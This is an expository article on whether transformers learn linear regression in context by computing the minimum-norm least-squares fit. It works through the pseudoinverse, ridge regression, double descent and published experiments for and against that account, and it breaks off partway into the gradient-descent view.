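# In-context learning as linear regression: the minimum-norm account and the evidence for and against it

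## Background: fitting a line when there are too few examples

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to improve at a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its standard sense and presented GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. Researchers had usually adapted language models to new tasks by fine-tuning, which means updating the weights on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put a few examples, typically 10 to 100, into the prompt and had the model continue the text.

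Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate in-context learning with the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →". The right continuation is "dog". The prompt doesn't mention French, English or translation, so only the two finished pairs show what the task is. Each finished pair is called a demonstration, and the unfinished item at the end is called the query.

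The same format works with numbers. Take the prompt "(3, 4) → 10, (1, 0) →", and suppose that the output is always a weighted sum of the two coordinates, with the same two weights every time. One demonstration isn't enough to determine two weights, so infinitely many continuations are consistent with it, including 1.2, 3.33 and 0. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, will still output some number. The minimum-norm account predicts 1.2, the number a statistician would get by fitting a linear rule to the demonstrations and, where many rules fit equally well, choosing the one with the smallest weights.

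Brown and colleagues meant their terminology to be neutral on whether a model learns a new task when it processes the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training data. The minimum-norm account bears on that question. A translation prompt is a poor test of it, because language models are trained on web text that contains plenty of French and English. With regression on random numbers, researchers know exactly what the training data contained and what the best possible answer is.

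### What a transformer layer does

A transformer first turns each item of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. In a language model the items are tokens (words or pieces of words), and in a regression experiment they are the inputs and outputs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention moves information between positions in the prompt. At every position, the network multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. This query is different from the query at the end of a prompt. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and attention outputs the average of the values,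 weighted by these fractions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likens this to a memory in which the query is a request, the keys are addresses and the values are the stored contents. In models that predict the next item, each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, so information from all the demonstrations can be combined only at the end of the prompt. A layer usually runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel.

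Much of the theory studies linear attention, which drops the softmax and uses the raw scores as multipliers. Large language models like GPT-3 don't work quite this way, but the output of linear attention has a simple closed formula, which makes proofs possible.

The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each part of the layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream. Later layers can use what earlier layers added to it, so a deeper network can carry out more steps in sequence.

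A transformer's weight matrices stay fixed once training ends. Only the vectors in the residual stream and the attention fractions the network computes from them change from prompt to prompt. If a transformer fits a linear rule to its demonstrations, it must do so using these vectors and fractions, in a single pass through the layers.

### Two kinds of model

Researchers have studied in-context learning in two kinds of transformer, and a good part of the dispute turns on the difference between them.

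A regression-trained transformer has only ever processed regression problems. Its prompts have the form

(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, x_query)

where each input x is a vector of d numbers, each output y is a single number, and the two are related by y = w · x. The vector w holds the d weights of the linear rule. For each training prompt, a program draws a new w at random from some distribution, the task prior, then draws the inputs and computes the outputs. The network predicts each output from the pairs before it, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of those predictions. Since w changes with every prompt and never appears in one, the network cannot do well by memorising a single rule. It has to make use of the demonstrations.

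The word "weights" therefore has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the network's millions of parameters, which are the same for every prompt, or the d entries of w, which belong to the task and differ from one prompt to the next. In the minimum-norm account, "smallest weights" always refers to w.

Garg and colleagues set the pattern for such experiments. They used 20-dimensional inputs and drew both the inputs and w from a standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean zero and variance one in each coordinate. They trained a network with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights from scratch, without any text. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) used a similar setup in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*. They put x and y in separate slots of vectors of d + 1 numbers and filled the unused slots with zeros, so the network could tell inputs from outputs by the position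 of the zeros.

A pretrained language model such as GPT-3 is instead trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. That text does not consist of lists of demonstrations from one family of tasks, and nobody trained the model to learn from such lists, but it can. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to using one name for what the two kinds of model do. They point out that a regression-trained transformer is given the same narrow family of tasks in training and in testing, and that all its training prompts are a series of pairs followed by a query. Such a model may have learned a method that a language model does not need or cannot learn.

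### Least squares and the underdetermined case

The standard way to fit a linear rule is least squares. Write the n demonstrated inputs as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d columns, and the n outputs as a vector y. A candidate w then predicts the outputs Xw, and least squares minimises the sum of squared errors, ‖y − Xw‖². When at least d of the demonstrations are independent, meaning that none of these inputs is a weighted sum of the others, there is exactly one minimiser:

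ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here Xᵀ is the transpose of X, with rows and columns swapped. Suppose the numeric prompt had contained a second demonstration, (1, 0) → 2. The two equations 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 10 and w₁ = 2 have the single solution (2, 1), so any method that fits the demonstrations exactly must find it. Prompts like this can show that a model fits linear rules, but they cannot test the minimum-norm account, which is about the rule a model uses when more than one fits the demonstrations.

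With only the demonstration (3, 4) → 10, the problem is underdetermined because there are fewer independent demonstrations than unknown weights. Every point on the line 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 10 is a solution. In general, n independent demonstrations in d dimensions leave d − n independent directions in which w can move without changing the fit. The formula above also fails here because XᵀX, the matrix with rows (9, 12) and (12, 16), has determinant 9 × 16 − 12 × 12 = 0 and therefore no inverse.

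Three of the rules on the line, with what they predict for three different queries:

| Rule (w₁, w₂) | Length of w | Query (6, 8) | Query (1, 0) | Query (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 20 | 1.2 | 0 |
| (10/3, 0) | 3.33 | 20 | 3.33 | 13.33 |
| (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 20 | 0 | −7.5 |

All three rules predict 20 for (6, 8), because that query is twice the demonstrated input and the demonstrated output is 10. Their predictions differ most for (4, −3), which is orthogonal to (3, 4) (the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0), so the demonstration gives no information about that direction. The query (1, 0) equals 0.12 × (3, 4) plus 0.16 × (4, −3). For this query, every rule on the line predicts 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 plus 0.16 times the rule's prediction for (4, −3), and the demonstration determines only the 1.2.

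### The minimum-norm solution

The norm of a vector, in the sense that matters here, is its Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, define the minimum-norm solution as the shortest vector among all those that minimise the squared error. One formula gives it in every case,

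ŵ = X⁺y

where X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of X, a generalisation of the matrix inverse that exists for every matrix. As Dereziński, Liang and Mahoney (2020), in *Exact expressions for double descent and implicit regularization via surrogate random design*, put it for data in which no rows or columns are redundant, this one estimator is the ordinary least-squares solution when n is greater than d and the minimum-norm solution of Xw = y when n is less than d. So "the model does least squares" and "the model uses the minimum-norm fit" need not be rival claims. The latter spells out what the former leaves open when demonstrations are scarce.

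When n is less than d and the demonstrations are linearly independent, the pseudoinverse is X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. In the example, XXᵀ = 3² + 4² = 25, so ŵ = (3, 4) × 10/25 = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2.

This vector is a multiple of the demonstrated input, and that is no coincidence. The minimum-norm solution always lies in the span of the demonstrated inputs, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them. Zhao gives a short proof. Let w† be an exact fit that lies in the span. Any other exact fit has the form w† + z, where z changes none of the predictions on the demonstrations and so is orthogonal to every demonstrated input. It is then orthogonal to w† as well, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

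‖w† + z‖² = ‖w†‖² + ‖z‖²

Every other exact fit is longer than w†. In the example, the exact fits are (1.2, 1.6) + t × (4, −3) for any number t. Their squared length is 4 + 25t², which is smallest at t = 0, where the fit is w†. Setting t to about 0.533 gives the rule (10/3, 0), and setting it to −0.3 gives (0, 2.5).

The minimum-norm rule has two consequences that matter for testing the account. First, it predicts 0 for any query orthogonal to all the demonstrated inputs, such as (4, −3). Second, its prediction from a single demonstration is close to what attention computes, especially linear attention. For a query q, it predicts y × (x · q)/‖x‖², which is the demonstrated output multiplied by a measure of similarity between the query and the demonstrated input. With several demonstrations, the prediction is still a weighted sum of similarities, but the weights come from (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and the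 hard part for a network is the correction this makes for overlap among the demonstrated inputs.

The minimum-norm rule need not be the true one. If the rule behind the prompt were (2, 1), which also turns (3, 4) into 10, the right answer for the query (1, 0) would be 2, not 1.2. When the outputs contain no noise, the minimum-norm fit recovers the projection of the true w onto the span of the demonstrations, so Garg and colleagues take this projection as the ideal target for a model with fewer demonstrations than dimensions. Hastie and colleagues calculate that, for Gaussian inputs with the same variance in every direction, the expected squared error on a new query is ‖w‖²(1 − n/d). With half as many demonstrations as dimensions, the fit misses half of the squared length of w on average.

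Euclidean length is also not the only way to measure the size of a rule. If size meant the sum of absolute values, the smallest rule in the example would be (0, 2.5), whose sum is 2.5, compared with 2.8 for (1.2, 1.6). Zhao uses a similar two-dimensional case to show that this measure favours sparse rules, in which many weights are exactly zero. The minimum-norm rule also depends on the units of the inputs. If the second coordinate were recorded in units half as large, the demonstration would read (3, 8) → 10. The minimum-norm weights would become about (0.41, 1.10), and the prediction for (1, 0) would fall from 1.2 to 0.41, although the underlying situation would be the same. Preferring a short w is therefore an assumption about the task, and it suits some families of tasks better than others.

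### Ridge regression

Ridge regression builds the preference for small weights into the fit itself. It minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where the number λ sets the strength of the penalty on length. For any λ above zero there is exactly one solution, whatever the number of demonstrations:

ŵ_λ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

Here I is the identity matrix. (Hastie and colleagues divide the squared error by n, so the λ here equals n times theirs.) The right-hand form begins with Xᵀ, so the ridge solution is also a weighted sum of the demonstrated inputs, and it too predicts 0 for the query (4, −3).

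In the example the formula reduces to (3, 4) × 10/(25 + λ). With λ = 5 it gives (1, 1.33), which is shorter than the minimum-norm solution but predicts 8.33 instead of 10 for the demonstrated input. With λ = 1 the weights are (1.15, 1.54), with λ = 0.1 they are (1.195, 1.594), and as λ shrinks towards zero they approach (1.2, 1.6). In general, as λ goes to zero, Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y tends to X⁺y, the minimum-norm solution, which is why Hastie and colleagues also call it "ridgeless" least squares. The left-hand form can't be evaluated at λ = 0, because the inverse does not exist there, but its limit does exist. Gradient descent that starts from w = 0 ends at the same solution, and ridge regression has a Bayesian reading in which λ reflects prior beliefs about w. The minimum-norm fit is therefore closely related to both rival accounts, one of which starts from gradient descent and the other from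 the Bayesian reading.

Ridge regression with a very small λ is hard to tell from the minimum-norm fit, because its solution approaches that fit as λ shrinks to zero. The choice between them matters when the outputs are noisy, since an exact fit reproduces the noise along with the signal. This does most harm when n is close to d. Hastie and colleagues calculate the effect for inputs with equal variance in every direction, in the limit of large n and d. By their formula, a problem with 20 dimensions, 10 demonstrations and noise of variance σ² has an expected squared error of about ‖w‖²/2 + σ². With 18 demonstrations, the first term drops to ‖w‖²/10, but the second rises to 9σ². Ridge regression with a well-chosen λ avoids this spike in error and has the lower error at every ratio of n to d in this setting. Training that rewarded accuracy on noisy prompts would therefore tend to move a network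 away from the minimum-norm fit.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that transformers do minimum-norm regression in context can be read in three ways, each stronger than the last, and evidence for a weaker reading does not establish a stronger one.

The weakest form of the claim is that the model and the minimum-norm fit predict nearly the same number when given the same demonstrations and query. Akyürek and colleagues measure this by the average squared difference between the two methods' predictions over randomly drawn prompts. They built underdetermined regression problems so that different valid learning rules would give different answers. Without such prompts, the measure would not be informative. Because it averages over a particular distribution of prompts, the difference can be small even if the two methods disagree on unusual prompts.

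A stronger claim is that the network's layers carry out a procedure that produces the minimum-norm fit. Matching outputs are not enough to establish this, because the pseudoinverse formula, ridge regression with a tiny λ and a long run of gradient descent all compute practically the same prediction in different ways. Telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network, or from cases where the procedures fail differently. A mathematical proof that some setting of a transformer's weights would run a given procedure is useful, but it shows only that the architecture allows that procedure, and training may produce a different one.

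The strongest claim is that pretrained language models also compute the minimum-norm fit when given ordinary prompts. Shen and colleagues, writing about gradient descent, distinguish two hypotheses: that for a given task there exist transformer weights that implement the algorithm, and that the weights produced by pretraining on text implement it for any well-defined task. The same distinction applies to the minimum-norm account. Results from transformers trained on regression or with weights set by hand bear only on the first hypothesis and leave the second open. The minimum-norm account is also hard to apply to language models because a prompt such as "maison → house" contains no x, y or w. To claim that a model fits the shortest w to this prompt, one must first specify which vectors inside the model are the inputs and outputs. The minimum-norm solution depends on the coordinates, so different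 choices would lead to different predictions.

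## The view that transformers compute the minimum-norm least-squares fit

The minimum-norm account goes back to two 2022 studies of transformers trained on linear regression. Garg and colleagues found that their transformer's errors were close to those of least squares for every number of demonstrations they tried. Akyürek and colleagues reused much of that setup but compared predictions instead of errors, and found that the transformer's predictions followed the minimum-norm fit when demonstrations were scarce. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) credits both studies with arguing that such transformers implement ordinary least squares.

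The view is appealing partly because it has no adjustable parameters. Ridge regression has a penalty λ, and gradient descent has a step size and a number of steps, so a researcher can often tune either one to resemble a network after the fact. The formula ŵ = X⁺y gives a single answer for each prompt, so a researcher can work out in advance what the network should do, including on prompts unlike any in its training.

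### Predictions for prompts without noise

Garg and colleagues use 20-dimensional inputs and draw both the inputs and the weights from Gaussians. In this setting, a method that ignores the demonstrations and always answers 0 has an average squared error of ‖w‖², which averages d = 20 over random draws of w. Garg and colleagues divide their errors by d, so this method scores 1. The errors below are on that scale.

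For a standard Gaussian query, the average squared error of a linear rule ŵ is ‖w − ŵ‖². The minimum-norm fit misses only the part of w outside the span of the demonstrated inputs. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so n of them span a random n-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a share n/d of the squared length of w. The expected error is therefore 1 − n/d up to n = d, and 0 after that. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove that 1 − n/d is exact for any d and any n up to d, so it applies even when d is only 20. In that case, the predicted error falls by 0.05 with each demonstration, to 0.75 after 5, 0.5 after 10 and 0 after 20.

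For a query orthogonal to all the demonstrated inputs, the minimum-norm fit predicts 0, so the expected error stays at 1 even with 19 demonstrations, the largest number for which such a query exists. If the query repeats a demonstrated input, the fit predicts that demonstration's output, because it matches the demonstrations exactly.

If a network's answers are linear in the query and match both of these predictions, it can hardly be using any rule other than the minimum-norm fit. Any query is the sum of a part in the span of the demonstrated inputs and a part orthogonal to that span. The part in the span is a weighted sum of the demonstrated inputs, so a linear method that returns the right output for each of them must return the same weighted sum of their outputs. If the method also returns 0 for the orthogonal part, its answer to the whole query is the minimum-norm prediction.

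The account also predicts that if every input in the prompt, including the query, grows by a factor of c, the prediction will grow by exactly the same factor. The outputs y = w · x grow by c and X⁺ shrinks by c, so ŵ stays the same and is applied to a query that is c times larger. Rescaling a single coordinate does change the minimum-norm rule, but here all coordinates change together. If w grows by a factor of c instead, so do ŵ and the prediction. With 20 or more demonstrations, the error should be 0 at every scale.

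Ridge regression behaves differently. Its predictions grow in exact proportion to w, but shrinking the inputs to a third of their size has the same effect as multiplying λ by 9. Any method with a constant tuned to the usual size of the inputs will have a similar problem.

### Noise and the peak at n = d

The account's most distinctive prediction is that noise in the demonstrated outputs makes the error peak near n = d. Suppose that the true rule is (1, 0) and the prompt contains the demonstration (1, 0) → 1. The minimum-norm fit is (1, 0), which is correct. A second demonstration has the input (1, 0.1) and a true output of 1, but noise changes the output to 1.1. The only rule that fits both demonstrations is (1, 1). An error of 0.1 in one output has changed the second weight by 1, because the fit divides that error by the difference between the two inputs, which is also 0.1.

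*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes the general case in the same way. When n is close to d, a new input lies mostly in the span of the earlier inputs, with only a small component outside it. The fit then becomes very sensitive to noise in the direction of that component.

The size of the effect follows from the pseudoinverse formula. The noisy outputs are y = Xw + e, where the entries of e are independent and have variance s². The fit X⁺y is the projection of w onto the span of the demonstrated inputs, plus a noise term X⁺e. The noise term lies in that span and the part of w that the fit misses is orthogonal to it, so the squared error is the sum of their squared lengths. On average, the squared length of X⁺e is s² times the sum of the n diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each entry is the reciprocal of the squared distance from one input to the span of the others.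 For Gaussian inputs, that squared distance is a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard Gaussian variables, and its reciprocal averages 1/(d − n − 1).

Adding up the n entries gives the expected squared error below the peak. Above the peak, the same argument works with the rows and columns of X exchanged. Leaving out the noise in the query's own output, which no method can predict, the formulas of Belkin and colleagues are

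‖w‖²(1 − n/d) + s²n/(d − n − 1)  for n ≤ d − 2

s²d/(n − d − 1)  for n ≥ d + 2

When n is d − 1, d or d + 1, the expected error is infinite, because nearly linearly dependent inputs are common enough for their huge errors to dominate the average. An experiment with a finite number of prompts shows a high peak in the error instead. These formulas are exact, whereas the formula of Hastie and colleagues holds in the limit of large n and d. For 18 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, the noise term is 9s² under the limiting formula and 18s² under the exact one.

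For d = 20, the predicted errors are as follows, again divided by d:

| Demonstrations | Error without noise | Error with noise of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0 | infinite |
| 22 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.05 |

With noise, 18 demonstrations are no better than none, and clearly worse than 15. Statisticians call a curve that falls, rises and falls again double descent. The term usually describes what happens as a model grows, but Nakkiran shows the same shape for a model of fixed size as the number of examples grows. With 1,000 dimensions, a w of length 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error given by Nakkiran's approximate formula rises from 0.19 at 900 examples to 1.0 at 990.

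The peak is good evidence for the minimum-norm account because it is a flaw that ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty does not have. A network that shows the peak therefore shares a specific weakness of the unpenalised fit.

### Accuracy on familiar prompts

Garg and colleagues trained their GPT-2-style network, which has 9.5 million weights, for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 new, noise-free prompts. Its error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40, while least squares has an error of 0 in both cases. With fewer than 20 demonstrations, the network's error stayed close to that of least squares.

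Simpler baselines do much worse than the network. One estimates w by averaging y times x over the demonstrations, without correcting for overlap among the inputs. Its expected error is (d + 1)/n, or about 0.53 with 40 demonstrations, which is more than 800 times the network's error. Another averages the outputs of the three demonstrations nearest to the query.

Memorising the training weight vectors cannot explain the result either. The network was trained on 32 million different vectors. Garg and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of these for each new prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2. They then trained a network on only 10,000 distinct vectors, for which the best match would leave an error of about 0.5. This network was nearly as accurate on new vectors as the original.

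Garg and colleagues also measured how the network's prediction changes with the query, because a low error does not directly show which rule the network applies. For a linear rule, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query is the weight vector. They computed this gradient for 1,280 random prompts and compared its direction with those of the true w and the projection of w onto the span of the demonstrated inputs. The gradient aligned almost perfectly with the projection for every number of demonstrations, and with w from 20 demonstrations on.

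When demonstrations are few, w and its projection point in very different directions. With 5 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about √(5/20), or 0.5, so a gradient that lines up with the projection is far from lining up with w. The comparison ignores length, so it would not detect a gradient that had the right direction but was too short. However, a rule with such a gradient would have a higher error than Garg and colleagues measured.

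They also held the demonstrations fixed and moved the query along a random line through the origin. For queries of roughly the length used in training, the network's answers stayed close to the straight line that the projected rule predicts. The match was little worse when the query was twice as long or 16 times shorter.

### Prompts unlike those in training

The training queries were drawn at random, so the network was not trained on queries exactly orthogonal to the demonstrated inputs. Its answers to such queries were still close to 0, with an error close to the predicted 1. This was true even of the smallest network that Garg and colleagues trained, which had 0.2 million weights. When the query repeated a demonstrated input, the error was 0.001 with 10 or 20 demonstrations and 0.0005 with 40. The best achievable error for a random query with 10 demonstrations is 0.5, so the network was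 clearly using the repeated demonstration, and the other nine did not disrupt its prediction.

By the argument above, if the network's answers are linear in the query, passing both the orthogonal-query test and the repetition test indicates the minimum-norm rule. Neither test is enough alone, because ridge regression also gives 0 for orthogonal queries, and every exact fit passes the repetition test, even one with needlessly large weights.

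Garg and colleagues then added noise of variance 1 to the demonstrated outputs. The network's error followed that of least squares closely except when the number of demonstrations was near 20, and it showed the double-descent peak. This is perhaps the study's best evidence for the minimum-norm account, because the training prompts had no noise and so did not directly train the network's behaviour on noisy ones. A method designed for noisy data would also have avoided the peak.

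The looser match near 20 is not surprising, because the fit is most sensitive to small disturbances there, and small inaccuracies in the network's arithmetic would act much like noise in the outputs. Even on clean prompts, the network's error at that point is 0.02 instead of 0.

In another test, all the inputs came from a random 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional space, so the minimum-norm fit should reach zero error after 10 demonstrations. The network's error was 0.036 with 10 demonstrations, 0.0014 with 20 and 0.00057 with 40. With more than 10 demonstrations, these inputs are linearly dependent, so XXᵀ has no inverse and the formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y fails, though the pseudoinverse still works. Garg and colleagues conclude that the network has a valid way of separating out overlapping inputs.

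The network had trained on prompts somewhat like the ones in this test. To speed up training, Garg and colleagues began with inputs in which only the first 5 coordinates were nonzero and added one coordinate every 2,000 steps, so for the first 30,000 steps the prompts had more demonstrations than active dimensions. However, those subspaces always lay along the coordinate axes, while the test used random ones. A network trained on 20-dimensional inputs without this schedule behaved much the same in most of the tests.

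Garg and colleagues also gave all the demonstrated inputs the same pattern of positive and negative signs, so the query almost always lay in a different region of the space. This does not affect least squares once there are 20 demonstrations. The network's errors were 0.062 with 20 demonstrations and 0.004 with 40, about three and seven times its errors on ordinary prompts. They were still far below those of the nearest-neighbour baseline, which does poorly because it has no close neighbours to average.

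### Where the predictions fail

The account does worst on scale. With 40 demonstrations, the minimum-norm fit has an error of 0 whatever the size of the inputs or of w. Garg and colleagues measured these errors for the network:

| Factor | w rescaled | Inputs rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

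Tripling w and tripling the inputs have the same effect on the outputs in the prompt, so the unfamiliar size of the outputs cannot explain why the error is about 20 times larger when the inputs triple. Something in the network depends on the size of the inputs in a way that the pseudoinverse formula does not. A fixed ridge penalty would not explain the pattern either, because it would do more harm when the inputs are small and less when they are large, while the network fails in both cases.

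Garg and colleagues compared networks with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million weights and found that larger networks did not consistently do better on rescaled inputs. Results also varied a lot between training runs, even in 10 dimensions.

The network also clearly failed to match least squares in one other case, when inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. Garg and colleagues made the variance along the i-th direction proportional to 1/i², so the weakest of the 20 directions had 1/400 of the variance of the strongest. They kept the average squared length of the inputs the same as in training. Dereziński and colleagues find that such uneven variances make the error of the minimum-norm fit drop more steeply when n is below d, since the first few demonstrations already cover the directions that matter most. The network reproduced this steep drop and matched least squares up to 10 demonstrations.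 Its error then levelled off, while the least-squares error kept falling to 0.

The ten strongest directions contain about 97% of the variance in this test. The plateau therefore means that the network learned most of the rule but not the weights along the weak directions, which an exact solver would recover from 20 demonstrations. Larger networks did considerably better on this test, unlike on the scaling test.

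These failures rule out the claim that the network computes X⁺y for every prompt. It may still approximate X⁺y well for inputs of roughly the size and spread found in training. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) later reported similar failures on unfamiliar regression targets, and *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* reported them on deliberately manipulated prompts.

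### A direct comparison with rival methods

Garg and colleagues mostly compared the network's answers with the correct ones, while Akyürek and colleagues compared them with the answers other methods gave on the same prompts. They drew the 8-dimensional inputs and the weights from standard Gaussians, added no noise, and put 40 demonstrations in each prompt. Of the network sizes they tried, they chose the one with the lowest error on held-out data, which had 16 layers, 4 attention heads and 512-dimensional vectors.

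The first measure, the squared prediction difference, is the average squared gap between two methods' predictions. The second, the implicit linear weight difference, is the squared distance between two linear rules, each fitted to one method's answers to many new queries given the same fixed set of demonstrations.

For standard Gaussian queries, if both methods give answers that are linear in the query, the average squared gap between their answers equals the squared distance between their weight vectors. The two measures can therefore differ only when the network's answers are not linear in the query.

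The rivals were

- two nearest-neighbour methods, one that averages the outputs of the three closest demonstrations and one that gives closer ones more weight;
- a single step of gradient descent on all the demonstrations at once;
- one pass of gradient descent through the demonstrations, one at a time;
- ridge regression, with least squares as the case λ = 0.

Least squares was the closest match on both measures. For almost any number of demonstrations, its difference from the network, divided by the dimension, was below 0.01. The other methods matched the network considerably less well, and the nearest-neighbour methods did especially poorly. With fewer than eight demonstrations, when many rules fit the data, Akyürek and colleagues describe the network's predictions as "reliably consistent with this minimum-norm predictor".

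With 4 demonstrations in 8 dimensions, a threshold of 0.01 is strict enough to distinguish the minimum-norm fit from a single step of gradient descent from w = 0, even with the best step size for that number of demonstrations. The gradient step has an expected error of 1 − 4/13, or about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the minimum-norm fit, and the squared difference between the two averages 0.19, about 20 times the threshold. A very small ridge penalty would still go undetected. In a direction where XXᵀ has an eigenvalue of 8, a penalty of λ = 0.1 shrinks the fitted weight by only about 1.2%, which adds roughly 0.00015 of that component's squared size to the difference.

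In an appendix, Akyürek and colleagues test how well any linear rule could describe the network's answers. They find that the answers become linear only gradually as the number of demonstrations approaches eight. The network's implied function is therefore not purely linear in the cases the minimum-norm account is mainly meant to explain. This weakens the argument from orthogonal and repeated queries, which assumed linearity. The implicit linear weight difference does not capture this nonlinearity, because it is calculated from the linear rule nearest to the network's answers.

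### Why scarce demonstrations are the real test

With at least d independent demonstrations and no noise, only one set of weights fits exactly, so testing how a network chooses between exact fits requires fewer than d demonstrations. The choice can greatly affect the error. For example, a method given 10 demonstrations in 20 dimensions can fit them exactly using only the first 10 coordinates, with the other weights set to 0. However, the 10 ignored coordinates act as noise in the outputs, and the method has exactly as many weights to fit as demonstrations. By Belkin and colleagues' theorem, its expected error is infinite, compared with 0.5 for the minimum-norm fit.

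The network clearly does not choose its rule like that. There is, however, a simple reason why any accurate network had to agree with the minimum-norm fit in these experiments. The true answer to a query is the minimum-norm prediction plus a remainder, which comes from the part of w that the demonstrations leave open. When w is Gaussian, that part is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one. The remainder therefore averages 0 whatever the network answers, and with errors divided by d,

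network's error = (1 − n/d) + average squared difference from the minimum-norm fit

Below n = d, the squared prediction difference thus equals the network's excess error over least squares. A network with nearly the lowest possible error must also closely match the minimum-norm fit, whatever method it uses internally. Akyürek and colleagues' comparison confirms that training succeeded, but it adds little to what Garg and colleagues' error curve already showed about that method.

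The match between the network's predictions and the minimum-norm fit therefore also depends on the training tasks. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the network's predictions correspond to small weights because the regression weights in its training tasks came from a Gaussian centred at zero, and a network that Garg and colleagues trained on sparse rules had lower errors than the minimum-norm fit. Tests on unfamiliar prompts are more informative because low error in training did not guarantee their outcome. They produced both the most striking successes, such as the noise peak, and the clearest failures.

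### Many procedures, one answer

Even a perfect match between a transformer's outputs and those of the minimum-norm fit would not identify the procedure the transformer uses, because direct inversion, ridge regression with a tiny penalty, and a long run of gradient descent from w = 0 all give practically the same weights. Gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm fit because each step adds a weighted sum of the demonstrated inputs to w. This keeps w in the span of those inputs, where the only exact fit is the minimum-norm one.

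Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer could carry out a direct method. They use the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix A when a new demonstration adds xxᵀ to it:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹/(1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

If A starts as λI, adding the demonstration (3, 4) → 10 gives the rule (3, 4) × 10/(25 + λ), which is the ridge solution for that prompt. Repeating the update for each demonstration in a longer prompt gives that prompt's ridge solution, which is close to the minimum-norm fit when λ is very small.

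The trained network can't be following this construction as written. Each update takes about a dozen operations, and each operation uses a layer, so 40 demonstrations would need hundreds of layers, but the network has 16. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) describes a shallower construction that approximates least squares to near-optimal accuracy with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically. For the simplest case, a line with a slope and an intercept, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) build the least-squares prediction from linear attention. All these results concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights.

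Akyürek and colleagues distinguish what a system computes from how it computes it, using terms borrowed from the neuroscientist David Marr, and they present their comparison as an answer to the first question. Their shallower networks matched ridge regression or a single gradient step better than they matched least squares, so the exact fit may be the result of an approximate method converging when it has enough layers.

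## The view that the model runs an iterative optimiser

A transformer could reach the minimum-norm fit without computing a pseudoinverse. On this view, its layers carry out the steps of an optimiser such as gradient descent, each slightly improving a rough fit, and the steps converge to the minimum-norm fit. How close a network gets depends on how many layers it has and how much each one improves the fit.

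Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues give the best-known version of this view in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). They propose that a transformer trained on regression prompts constructs a loss function from the demonstrations and lowers it by gradient steps within a single forward pass. They suspect that language models work in a similar way, but their experiments use small transformers trained on regression.

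Researchers have proved much more about a single layer of linear attention than about deeper networks. For a single layer, they have proved that some setting of the weights makes the layer perform one step of gradient descent, that this setting gives the lowest possible training error, and that training finds it from suitable starting weights.

### Where the steps lead

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. For half the squared error, ½‖y − Xw‖², one step is

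w ← w + ηXᵀ(y − Xw)

where η is the step size. The vector y − Xw holds the residuals, the parts of the outputs that the current rule fails to predict. Xᵀ(y − Xw) is the sum of the demonstrated inputs, each multiplied by its residual, which is why w never leaves their span if it starts at 0.

To complete the proof, the residuals must vanish. Multiplying the step by X and subtracting the result from y gives an update for the residuals r alone:

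r ← (I − ηXXᵀ)r

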